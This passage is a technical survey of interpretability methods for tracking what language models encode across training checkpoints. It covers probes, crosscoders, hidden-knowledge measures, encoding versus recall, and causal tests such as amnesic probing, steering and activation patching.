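In the third row, a typical sentence describes someone who lied to her parents to "protect" her younger brother, and its partner replaces "protect" with "humiliate". The pairs are meant to ensure that the probe can succeed only if the model combines the words. The start date is approximate, since it ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four random splits, each with only 40 test pairs.

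The order in the table exactly matches that of the word-count baselines, as Reblitz-Richardson points out. The dates may therefore reflect only how well single words predict the answer, rather than the model learning moral words first and how to combine them later.

Testing the probe on items built differently from those it was trained on gives better evidence. The 200 pairs in the third row use four constructions, which place the moral difference in the motive, the target, the consequence or the people's roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three of these and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. At the end of pretraining, the probes averaged 0.848 on the unseen construction, against 0.598 for word counts. Earlier in training, this transfer score rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.78 at step 5,000 and leveled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000.

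Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the model takes moral value from context may be too strong. A word-count classifier treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, but a language model's representations of single words probably encode that both are pleasant and that "humiliate" and "guilty" are not. A probe could transfer partly by using that information. Some pairs would work against this explanation, such as bread for a "hungry" stranger and bread for a "wealthy" one, and the signal is strongest in the middle layers, where the model has been able to combine words. A probe on the averaged word vectors that enter the first layer would be a stricter baseline than the word-count classifier.

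The ceiling of 0.77 is also hard to interpret, because the model may encode these distinctions imperfectly, or averaging over tokens may have thrown away word-order information the probe needed.

### Noise tolerance when accuracy stops moving

To follow a representation after accuracy has leveled off, Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to the test activations until the probe fails. The critical noise is

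σ* = the smallest tested σ at which accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6

where ε is independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every number of h. The tested values run from 0.1 to 100, and a layer that never fails gets the maximum.

For a linear probe, this noise moves a sentence toward or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ. A correctly classified sentence at distance d from the boundary stays on the right side with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all sentences were correctly classified and equally far from the boundary, accuracy would fall to 0.6 at σ ≈ 4d. Critical noise therefore mainly measures distance from the boundary, which can change while accuracy stays at 95%.

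Critical noise depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles, the distances between them and the critical noise double too, although the sentences are no easier to tell apart. Average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which could suggest that the moral distinction had become more fragile. But when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer at each checkpoint to the same typical activation size, the decline disappeared (13.8 at step 4,000, 15.0 at step 36,000). Scale also affected comparisons between layers, because the typical activation in OLMo 2 1B grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. At the last checkpoint, critical noise was about seven times as high in late layers as in early ones before rescaling, and about twice as high after.

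Reblitz-Richardson still recommends unscaled noise for comparing the same layer at different checkpoints. That seems wrong, because rescaling removed a decline over training, which it could do only if activation sizes had also changed between checkpoints.

The best evidence that noise tolerance adds anything to probe accuracy comes from an experiment by Reblitz-Richardson, who fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on three kinds of text: moral stories, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and non-moral prose by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in each case, but the model trained on the repeated statements tolerated less noise. After a correction for scale, the gap between it and the story-trained model was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91, which only just excludes zero.

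### Test items that disappear as the model learns

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) tested whether a model's activations carry information about an answer before the model can give it. The model had 30 million parameters and learned an artificial world where it had to follow chains of relations from one entity to another, with 40 possible answers. The probe was given only questions the model had not yet answered correctly, and had to predict the answer from the activations just before the point where the model would give it.

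When the questions were English-like sentences, the probe was right 5.6% of the time. Chance was 2.5%, a probe on an untrained model also scored 2.5%, and a baseline based only on how common each answer was scored 4.8%. The signal was weak, and all the correct predictions came from 16 of the 40 answers. The reported p-value of 0.013 comes from shuffling the labels. Probes on shuffled labels averaged only 2.9%, so the p-value doesn't establish that the probe beats the frequency baseline. The result was clearer on a version of the task with symbols, where the probe scored 10.2% and both the untrained model and the frequency baseline scored 4.6%.

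Lam-Muir had planned to plot this accuracy over training but found that no valid curve was possible. The test set included only questions the model still got wrong, so questions left it as the model learned them. Suppose a test set has 50 easy questions, on which the probe is right 60% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it is right 10% of the time, for an overall score of 35%. If the model learns to answer all the easy questions, they drop out and the score falls to 10%, even if the activations for the hard questions have not changed. With a different mix, removing the learned questions could raise the score instead.

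In Lam-Muir's data, only about 55% of eligible questions were still eligible one checkpoint later, and none stayed eligible through the whole stage. No fixed set of questions included each of the 40 answers at least twice, even for two consecutive checkpoints. Lam-Muir therefore reported that the curve was impossible to evaluate, rather than that the signal didn't grow.

Studies of latent knowledge are prone to selection bias because the items of interest are those the earlier checkpoint gets wrong. The simplest remedy is to choose the items without looking at any checkpoint's behavior and keep all of them for every checkpoint. If the analysis has to focus on failures, researchers should select them using one batch of sampled answers and measure behavior on another, since some failures in the first batch will be due to chance.

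### One fixed probe or a fresh one each time

So far, each checkpoint has had its own probe. Training one probe and applying it to every checkpoint can give the opposite result.

Training can change the direction along which a model encodes a distinction. If the activations at step 10,000 were a rotation of those at step 5,000, a fresh probe trained at each checkpoint would do equally well at both, because rotation preserves the distances between sentences. A fixed probe, trained at step 5,000 and reused at step 10,000, might do no better than chance. Testing whether any direction carries the distinction therefore requires a fresh probe, since a fixed probe tests only whether its original direction still does.

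Fresh probes are therefore the better way to find out whether an earlier checkpoint had a concept. Wang and colleagues trained them for 12 concepts at every layer of 19 checkpoints each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, with a random-label control for every probe. They also trained a probe for verb number in Pythia-410M. Its selectivity rose fastest around step 297, while the model's choice between singular and plural verbs improved fastest around step 1,414. The exact gap is uncertain because the two measurements used different sentences and the checkpoints are far apart.

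A fixed probe is the right test for a monitor that developers build once and want to keep using on later versions of a model. But it is particularly misleading if its score was part of the training objective, because training may have moved the information to a direction the probe doesn't cover. Only a newly trained probe would then find it.

When a new probe is trained at each checkpoint, each score depends partly on chance in the fit. The items, the number of labels and the training settings should stay the same across checkpoints. Putting the activations on a common scale first also helps, since a learning rate that suits large activations may be too low for small ones. Two probes trained on different halves of the data at a single checkpoint will point in somewhat different directions. The angle between probes from different checkpoints suggests that the representation has drifted only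 if it is larger than that.

### Matching features across checkpoints with crosscoders

Training a probe requires examples labeled for the concept, but sparse dictionaries, or sparse autoencoders, are trained without labels. They learn thousands of directions, called features, and approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then examine the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to describe what it responds to.

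If each checkpoint has its own dictionary, there is no reason for feature 212 in one to correspond to feature 212 in another. Matching them afterward is unreliable, because dictionaries learn partly different features even when only their random starting points differ. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints together. For the same piece of text, it takes the activations x_c from each checkpoint c and computes

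f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list f says how active each feature is and is the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own matrix D_c and so its own direction for every feature. A feature can therefore rotate during training and keep its number. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing the activations plus a penalty on active features, which keeps f sparse.

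The length of a feature's direction shows how strongly it figures in each checkpoint. For two checkpoints, the usual summary is

‖D₂ᵢ‖ / (‖D₁ᵢ‖ + ‖D₂ᵢ‖)

which is near 0 if feature i belongs to the earlier checkpoint, near 1 if it belongs to the later one, and near 0.5 if they share it.

In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. They ranked features by their estimated effect on subject-verb agreement. In Pythia, accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features responded to particular word pieces, such as "-ans". By 4 billion, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had appeared. Accuracy barely changed after that, but new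 features kept appearing, including one for nouns formed from verbs.

The sparsity penalty can make an old feature look new, which is a serious error when the goal is to find out whether the earlier checkpoint already had the concept. The penalty grows with the length of a feature's direction at every checkpoint. If a feature is present but weak at the earlier checkpoint, the crosscoder may reach a lower total loss by shrinking that direction to zero, even though reconstruction gets slightly worse. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) includes a variant that drops this penalty and keeps only the largest activations in each batch of text. Training a fresh probe for the feature on the earlier checkpoint is also a useful check before calling the feature new.

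Bayazit and colleagues add that the choice of checkpoints can affect the results, that features from very early checkpoints are harder to interpret, and that describing a feature involves judgment. They estimate that their method takes about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, so comparing dozens of checkpoints of a large model requires a lot of compute.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes other ways to keep features aligned. One starts each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous checkpoint's. Another is designed for fine-tuning, where both the model and the kind of text change. It starts with a dictionary for the base model and continues training it on the base model with the fine-tuning text, then on the fine-tuned model with the original text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with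 the fine-tuning text. A feature is likely to come from the fine-tuning only if it appears in the last combination and no other. Someone who compared only the first and last dictionaries might conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model a feature that the base model also has but needs only for the new text.

### What positive and negative results support

If a probe beats suitable controls on held-out items, the property can be read out for inputs of that kind, so it is not absent, though the model may not use it. The probe may also have found something that only correlates with the concept in the test items. Transfer to items built differently makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

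A negative result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low probe accuracy that a property is not encoded. A linear probe can miss information that is fully present. Suppose the activations clearly encode two independent yes-or-no properties, and the concept holds when exactly one of them is true. No flat boundary can separate the cases where the concept holds from those where it doesn't, so a linear probe will typically perform at chance. The information may also be at another layer or token, the probe may have had too few labels, or the test inputs may not have activated the concept.

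A more flexible probe can find the combination of two properties, but it can also compute things that the model never computes. The choice of probe should therefore depend on the claim, since success with a simple probe is better evidence that a property is readable, and failure with a flexible one is better evidence that it isn't.

Positive controls also help interpret negative results. If the same procedure, with the same number of labels, finds the concept at a later checkpoint and a comparably difficult property at the earlier one, then the procedure probably didn't cause the failure at the earlier checkpoint. Trying every layer, several token positions, and prompts that mention the concept rules out further explanations. If the procedure still doesn't find the concept at the earlier checkpoint, that is good evidence that the concept became more readable between the two checkpoints, though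 the earlier one may still have it stored in its weights.

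## Comparing what a model encodes with what it answers

A probe's score and a model's test score measure different things, so a gap between them can mislead. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 on multiple-choice questions about entities that occur exactly once in its pretraining corpus. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly, while a linear probe separated correct from incorrect cases with a score of 84%. This gap may overstate the model's unexpressed knowledge, because guessing gives 25% on four-option questions but about 50% in a two-way classification. A probe could also score well by detecting the model's mistakes, even if the model doesn't encode the right answers. Ye and colleagues warn that the two numbers are not directly comparable, and mostly compare how conditions rank on each measure.

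### Ranking candidate answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put internal and expressed knowledge on one scale by measuring how well different scores rank candidate answers to the same question. For a question q and a scoring method S, they compute

K(q, S) = (pairs in which S ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

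The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question. If K is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly according to S, while a random ranking gives a K of 0.5 on average. Only the order of the scores matters, so they can be in any units.

External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The simplest is the probability that the model writes the answer, and a variant corrects this for the answer's length. Another, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "correct" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. Internal scores can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

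Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Mongolia?" and there are four candidates, with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astana | No | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ulaanbaatar | Yes | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Beijing | No | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ulan Bator | Yes | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| **K** | | **1/4** | **3/4** | **4/4** |

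Two correct and two incorrect answers make four pairs. The probability of writing the answer ranks only one pair correctly, Ulaanbaatar over Beijing. P(True) misranks only Ulan Bator and Astana, and the probe ranks every pair correctly. The best external score is P(True)'s 0.75, so the relative gap is (1 − 0.75)/0.75, or 33%. If a gap like this held on average over many questions, the model would have hidden knowledge of those facts.

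The probe scores all four answers below 0.5, so a classifier with the usual cutoff would reject them all. This happened in one of the study's real examples, where the question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The probe's highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", but it ranked all eight pairs correctly. P(True) ranked five correctly, and the probability of writing the answer ranked three correctly.

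### Right answers that 1,000 samples miss

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 1,000 more. For the 64% of questions where the model had not produced the reference answer, they added it. Another language model graded the candidates. The internal score was the output of a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and candidate together.

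The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external scores in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

The way candidates are collected biases the comparison against scoring answers by the model's probability of writing them. Wrong answers become candidates because the model tends to write them, and the reference answer is added when the model didn't produce it. This bias doesn't explain the 40%, which compares the probe with P(True).

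In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Failure to produce an answer in 1,000 samples is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint lacks the fact. Such failures also limit the gain from sampling many answers and choosing the best. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had been added to the candidates.

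An added answer might also stand out because it comes from a database, while most of the others come from the model. One could check this by adding a reference answer taken from a different question, such as somebody else's record label, and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

It is unlikely that the tested facts came from the probe's training on labeled answers rather than from the language model. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no person asked about in one set was an answer in the other. Doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 questions barely changed the results, whereas a probe that was learning facts from the training data should have kept improving.

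The probe also can't succeed by recognizing easy questions, because if it used only the question, it would give every candidate answer the same score, and K counts ties as failures. Other studies are more exposed to this problem. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. On factual questions that one model got right and the other wrong, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. They had no advantage in mathematics.

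An answer's general plausibility could still help the probe in Gekhman and colleagues' study. Training a probe on another model's activations for the same questions and answers would show how much it helps. The informative cases would be facts that only one of the models knows, as in Ashuach and colleagues' study.

A probe's training examples also affect what it learns to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored associations, not whether its answer is true. A probe trained on a model's ordinary right and wrong answers might therefore learn to detect recall instead of correctness. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on questions where the model's most likely answer was right, and pairing that answer with a wrong one from the same model.

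The objection has more force against the size of the gap. The probe was trained to relate this model's activations to correctness, while the external scores had no comparable training. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how much a small adjustment can matter. They asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it always answered yes, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The model always answered yes because its score for "yes" was always higher, and raising the cutoff for the difference increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in ranking was less than one percentage point.

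A misplaced cutoff cannot produce the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because the gap depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. Villuri and colleagues' result is more damaging to studies that compare a probe with the model's plain answers. But Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every external score, and they tried only three external scores. A fairer test would train a small classifier on the output probabilities with the same 2,000 questions, and another on the text of the answers alone. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe.

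I think the objection therefore fails as an explanation of where the facts come from, but the 40% may shrink against better external scores.

### Measuring encoding and recall from behavior

Probes require access to a model's activations. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses only a model's answers, so its method works on closed models. The paper distinguishes facts a model doesn't have ("empty shelves") from facts it has but can't retrieve ("lost keys").

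The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model encodes a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, about 116 words on average, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question placed after the same text. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses were correct in at least one of these two versions. They turned off thinking (written reasoning before the answer) in these tests so that the model couldn't work the fact out.

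The model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes the same cutoff on all four questions in a set without being given the article. Two questions follow the direction of the original text and two reverse it. If the fact in the article is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question is "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and a reverse question is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

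Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, collecting eight responses to each question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model didn't encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share it encoded but couldn't recall grew.

Recall was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% and 63.3%, respectively. Reverse questions were also harder for nearly all models, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. The models could often recognize an answer they failed to produce.

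Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. Encoding requires passing one of two tests, while knowing requires passing all four of its tests. If a model passed each test for 90% of facts, independently, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, so the effect should be smaller, but reporting the pass rate for each question as well would be useful. The differences between popular and obscure facts are better evidence of a recall problem, since the same criteria apply to both.

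When Calderon and colleagues allowed thinking, models designed for it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but didn't directly know, and only 5–20% of the facts they didn't encode. Some facts just below the cutoff would also pass by chance on a second attempt without thinking, and repeating the test would show how many. But thinking made the models more consistently correct, which chance alone would not do.

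*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also finds that reasoning lets models recall simple facts that are otherwise practically unreachable. But inventing a false intermediate fact while reasoning makes a false final answer more likely.

### Where the two definitions disagree

Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may really be knowledge that a model can express in the right context. The two definitions would then often pick out the same facts, but they can also come apart:

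| What the checkpoint does | Ranking candidates (Gekhman and colleagues) | Encoding and recall (Calderon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the original sentence, but no score ranks the right answer well given only the question | Little internal or external knowledge | Encoded but not recalled |
| A probe ranks the right answer first, but the model can't produce it even in the original context | Hidden knowledge | Not encoded |
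| P(True) ranks the right answer first, but the model writes it only in the original context | Knowledge that is not hidden | Encoded but not recalled |

The case in the second row can occur because the probe receives each candidate answer as part of its input, so it only has to recognize the right one, which may take less information than producing it. One could test Calderon and colleagues' suggestion on the answers that never came up in 1,000 samples by giving the model the relevant passage up to the answer. If the model then supplied the answer, ordinary generation could produce the fact.

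### Memorized biographies that questions can't reach

The case in the first row of the table occurs in a controlled experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated 100,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They trained small language models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of all of them. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, whom it had seen only in biographies.

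When each person had only one biography and the sentences always came in the same order, the models memorized the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. But in the main experiment, their accuracy on questions about the test group averaged only 9.7%. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, also failed, as did many variations of fine-tuning. Birth dates were a partial exception, at 33%, probably because they always came directly after the name.

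Changing the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on the test group after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five per person in different words, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person in the same words, each in a random order | 70% |
| Five per person in different words and random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to try to read each fact from the models at different points in a biography. In the model trained with one biography per person, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, but a question provides only the person's name. After pretraining on varied, shuffled biographies,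 probes could read all six facts almost perfectly right after the person's name.

The model with fixed biographies would pass Calderon and colleagues' encoding test because it can complete the original text. Yet a probe given only the person's name finds almost nothing for most attributes. The facts are therefore stored but not readable, in the sense described earlier. Fine-tuning on a few examples would usually be expected to bring such facts out quickly, but here it did not. Failed fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that a checkpoint lacks a fact.

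The failure also depends on what else is in the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half the people from the start of training, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with one biography each. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned only on questions about them. Accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

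Later work supports the importance of varied wording but suggests that it isn't always necessary. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes research in which fine-tuning on questions worked only if the model had met the facts in several sentence templates during pretraining. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), however, Wu, Das and colleagues got models to answer questions about facts learned by rote. They trained pretrained models on fictional pairs, such as a person and their mother, joined by a meaningless token. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for one pass on 50 of the 100 facts for each relation, using a single meaningful prompt. Average accuracy across new prompts rose from 36% to 76%.

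The difference may be that these facts contained only the name, the token and the answer, with no university or birth date in between for the model to rely on. The models' earlier pretraining may also have helped, but it is probably not the full explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a later study found the original failure in a pretrained Llama model too.

### Repeating the measures at successive checkpoints

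Gekhman et al. and Calderon et al. tested finished models, so their results don't show when the gaps arose. Applying the same measures to a series of checkpoints requires some changes.

For the ranking measure, every checkpoint should get the same questions and candidate answers. If each checkpoint supplies its own wrong answers, an early one may produce absurd answers that are easy to rank below the right one, and K could fall later as the wrong answers become more plausible. Pooling answers from several checkpoints and adding the reference answer avoids this problem. Finding out which answers a particular checkpoint never produces still requires sampling from that checkpoint.

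Each checkpoint also needs a newly trained probe. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on questions the model answered correctly, but an early checkpoint may get few right. Using only questions that every checkpoint answers correctly keeps the training set the same but may leave mostly easy facts. If too few questions qualify, researchers can train on a fixed set whether or not the checkpoints answer correctly, though the probe may then learn to detect something other than correctness.

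For P(True), a base model again needs a document as its prompt, here one with several judged examples, half right and half wrong. The format can greatly affect the result. Villuri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-0.6B ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 91% of the time in a text-completion format. The post-trained version did so 60% of the time in that format and 89% in its own chat format. Using only the text-completion format would make it look as if post-training had removed knowledge.

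It is best to report internal and external K separately, because the relative gap alone can hide what changed:

| Invented result | Internal K, before → after | External K, before → after | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stage mainly improves expression | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 33% → 7% |
| The stage improves both | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 20% → 20% |

In the second case, the gap stays the same although the later checkpoint ranks far more answers correctly by either score.

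The researcher can track the encoding and recall of each fact from one checkpoint to the next. If one checkpoint completes the original passage but fails the questions, and the next also answers them correctly, the training in between probably improved recall. If only the later checkpoint completes the passage, it may have learned the fact in between. Base models are suited to completing passages, while post-trained models may do better with a question after the passage, so the test should keep both prompt formats. The passages must also come from text that the earlier checkpoint has processed. Ye and colleagues' method of searching OLMo 2's corpus can show whether the corpus contains a fact, but the researcher also needs the order of the data to know when the model processed it.

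*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can teach models to reason in ways that improve their access to stored facts. A model may therefore score higher on factual questions after reinforcement learning without having learned any new facts.

Wu and colleagues' experiment shows why it can be worth testing checkpoints that already look alike. They fine-tuned from several points in the rote-learning phase, each time on 50 facts about fictional authors for one pass:

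| Passes of rote learning | Recall with the meaningless token | Accuracy on new prompts after fine-tuning | Probability of the right answer on new prompts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

Recall was already perfect after six passes, but further rote learning made the facts easier to bring out with a different prompt. Testing only recall would have missed this change.

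## Testing whether the model uses the representation

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the representation. To test whether it does, researchers can remove the information, add more of it by steering, or patch in activations from another input or checkpoint. Any large enough change to the activations disturbs the model's behavior, so each intervention needs a control that changes them by a similar amount without targeting the concept.

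### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical information from BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They first trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech. For a probe with weights w, one can subtract the part of an activation h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

With its directions removed, the probe gives every word the same score. Other directions usually carry some of the same information, so the researchers trained a new probe on the cleaned activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy, which had been about 94% before the removal.

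The matched control removes an equal number of random directions:

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
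| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

BERT's last step clearly uses part of speech. Some of the accuracy lost from removing it might have been due to removing correlated information, so Elazar and colleagues also supplied the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3%. Phrase starts could also be read from the representation (always guessing the most common label scores 59%), but removing them did not reduce accuracy.

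Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but their control hardly supports this. Removing 738 random directions out of 768 destroys nearly all of the model's accuracy, and removing the directions that encode grammatical relations lowered it by only five points more. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal. Hiding the word also weakens the result for phrase starts. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% after removing information about phrase starts and to 57.5% after random removal, so the model may use that information slightly.

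If removing the information has no effect, the model may still have used it in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries. The model may also rely on a nonlinear encoding that linear probes miss.

### Adding it by steering

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. If the model uses the representation, positive and negative values of α should move the output in opposite directions. Steering with a random vector of the same length as v shows how much a change of that size affects the output regardless of its direction.

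In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted a model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering at right angles to it, for every model and dataset. But steering at right angles still often flipped around half the answers. Without this control, flips like these would have looked like evidence that the model uses the probe's direction.

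A failed steering attempt needs a different control. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) tests whether robot-control models use a representation of an imposed rotation when they turn to correct for it. At the same token, the researchers also steer along the direction for the target's bearing, to check whether an edit there can change the turn at all. They set the steering strength to shift the probe's reading by three standard deviations, so that the size of the edit is scaled to the activations' normal variation.

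Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, show why such a check matters. They gave Gemma 3 4B stories about gamblers and investors whose gains or losses were either on paper or realized, a distinction that affects how much risk people take next. A direction computed from 756 prompt pairs separated the two cases on new prompts. Steering along it at strengths from −50 to +150 left the median wager and risk choice unchanged, and the average wager rose slightly at both negative and positive strengths.

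Steering didn't affect the model's wagers, but this is only weak evidence that they don't depend on the represented property, because steering barely affected even the model's direct judgment of that property. When Walsh and Barkett had the model label each story "realized" or "paper", steering with a similar direction at a strength of +100 raised the share labeled "realized" only from 14% to 20%, and a strength of −100 lowered it to 12%.

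Removal can also show which directions a steering effect depends on. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), researchers steered what four models reported about themselves, then removed twelve directions associated with surface shortcuts. Removing these from the added vector left about 65% of the steering effect. Removing them from the model eliminated the effect, while removing twelve random directions left 99% of it. The vector's effect on the answers therefore depended on the shortcut directions, even though the vector didn't consist mainly of them.

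### Patching activations from another input

Patching uses activations that the network itself has produced. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in the property, copy the activations at a chosen layer and token from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output moves toward the first's. Replacing the same activations with random numbers shows how much of the effect comes from simply overwriting the original activations.

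In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used this control to study the early dip in Pythia's choice between names. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Pythia-160M at step 2,000 preferred "John" to "Mary" by an average of 0.753 logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities for the next token). They replaced the activations at the second "John" with those from a sentence in which Alice gives the drink. This moved the preference 0.953 logits toward the correct name, enough to reverse it.

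Patching in random numbers of the same overall size also moved the preference, by 0.920 logits, so the original patch may not have worked by removing the information that John appears twice. In the finished model, both replacements moved the preference about 4.12 logits the wrong way. The information stored at that position harms the model's answer early in training and helps later, but the experiment can't show which part of it is responsible.

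Dahiya and Blondin found a set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that favored the wrong name. In a narrower test, they replaced only what these heads received from the first mention of "John" with the corresponding values for the other name. The heads' contribution shifted toward the substituted name, which is good evidence that the heads copy names.

### Readable without effect, and the reverse

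Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in one fully trained network, which they had fine-tuned to count objects in images. The network has a token for each image patch and a summary token that it uses to produce the answer. They compared an image of two objects with a copy with one object deleted, and patched the token of the remaining object.

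In the middle layers, copying this object token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the one-object image already contained the same object. The token must carry information about the rest of the image, yet probes did poorly at recovering the count from object tokens at these layers. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching the object tokens no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang found the same pattern across 20 pairs of images.

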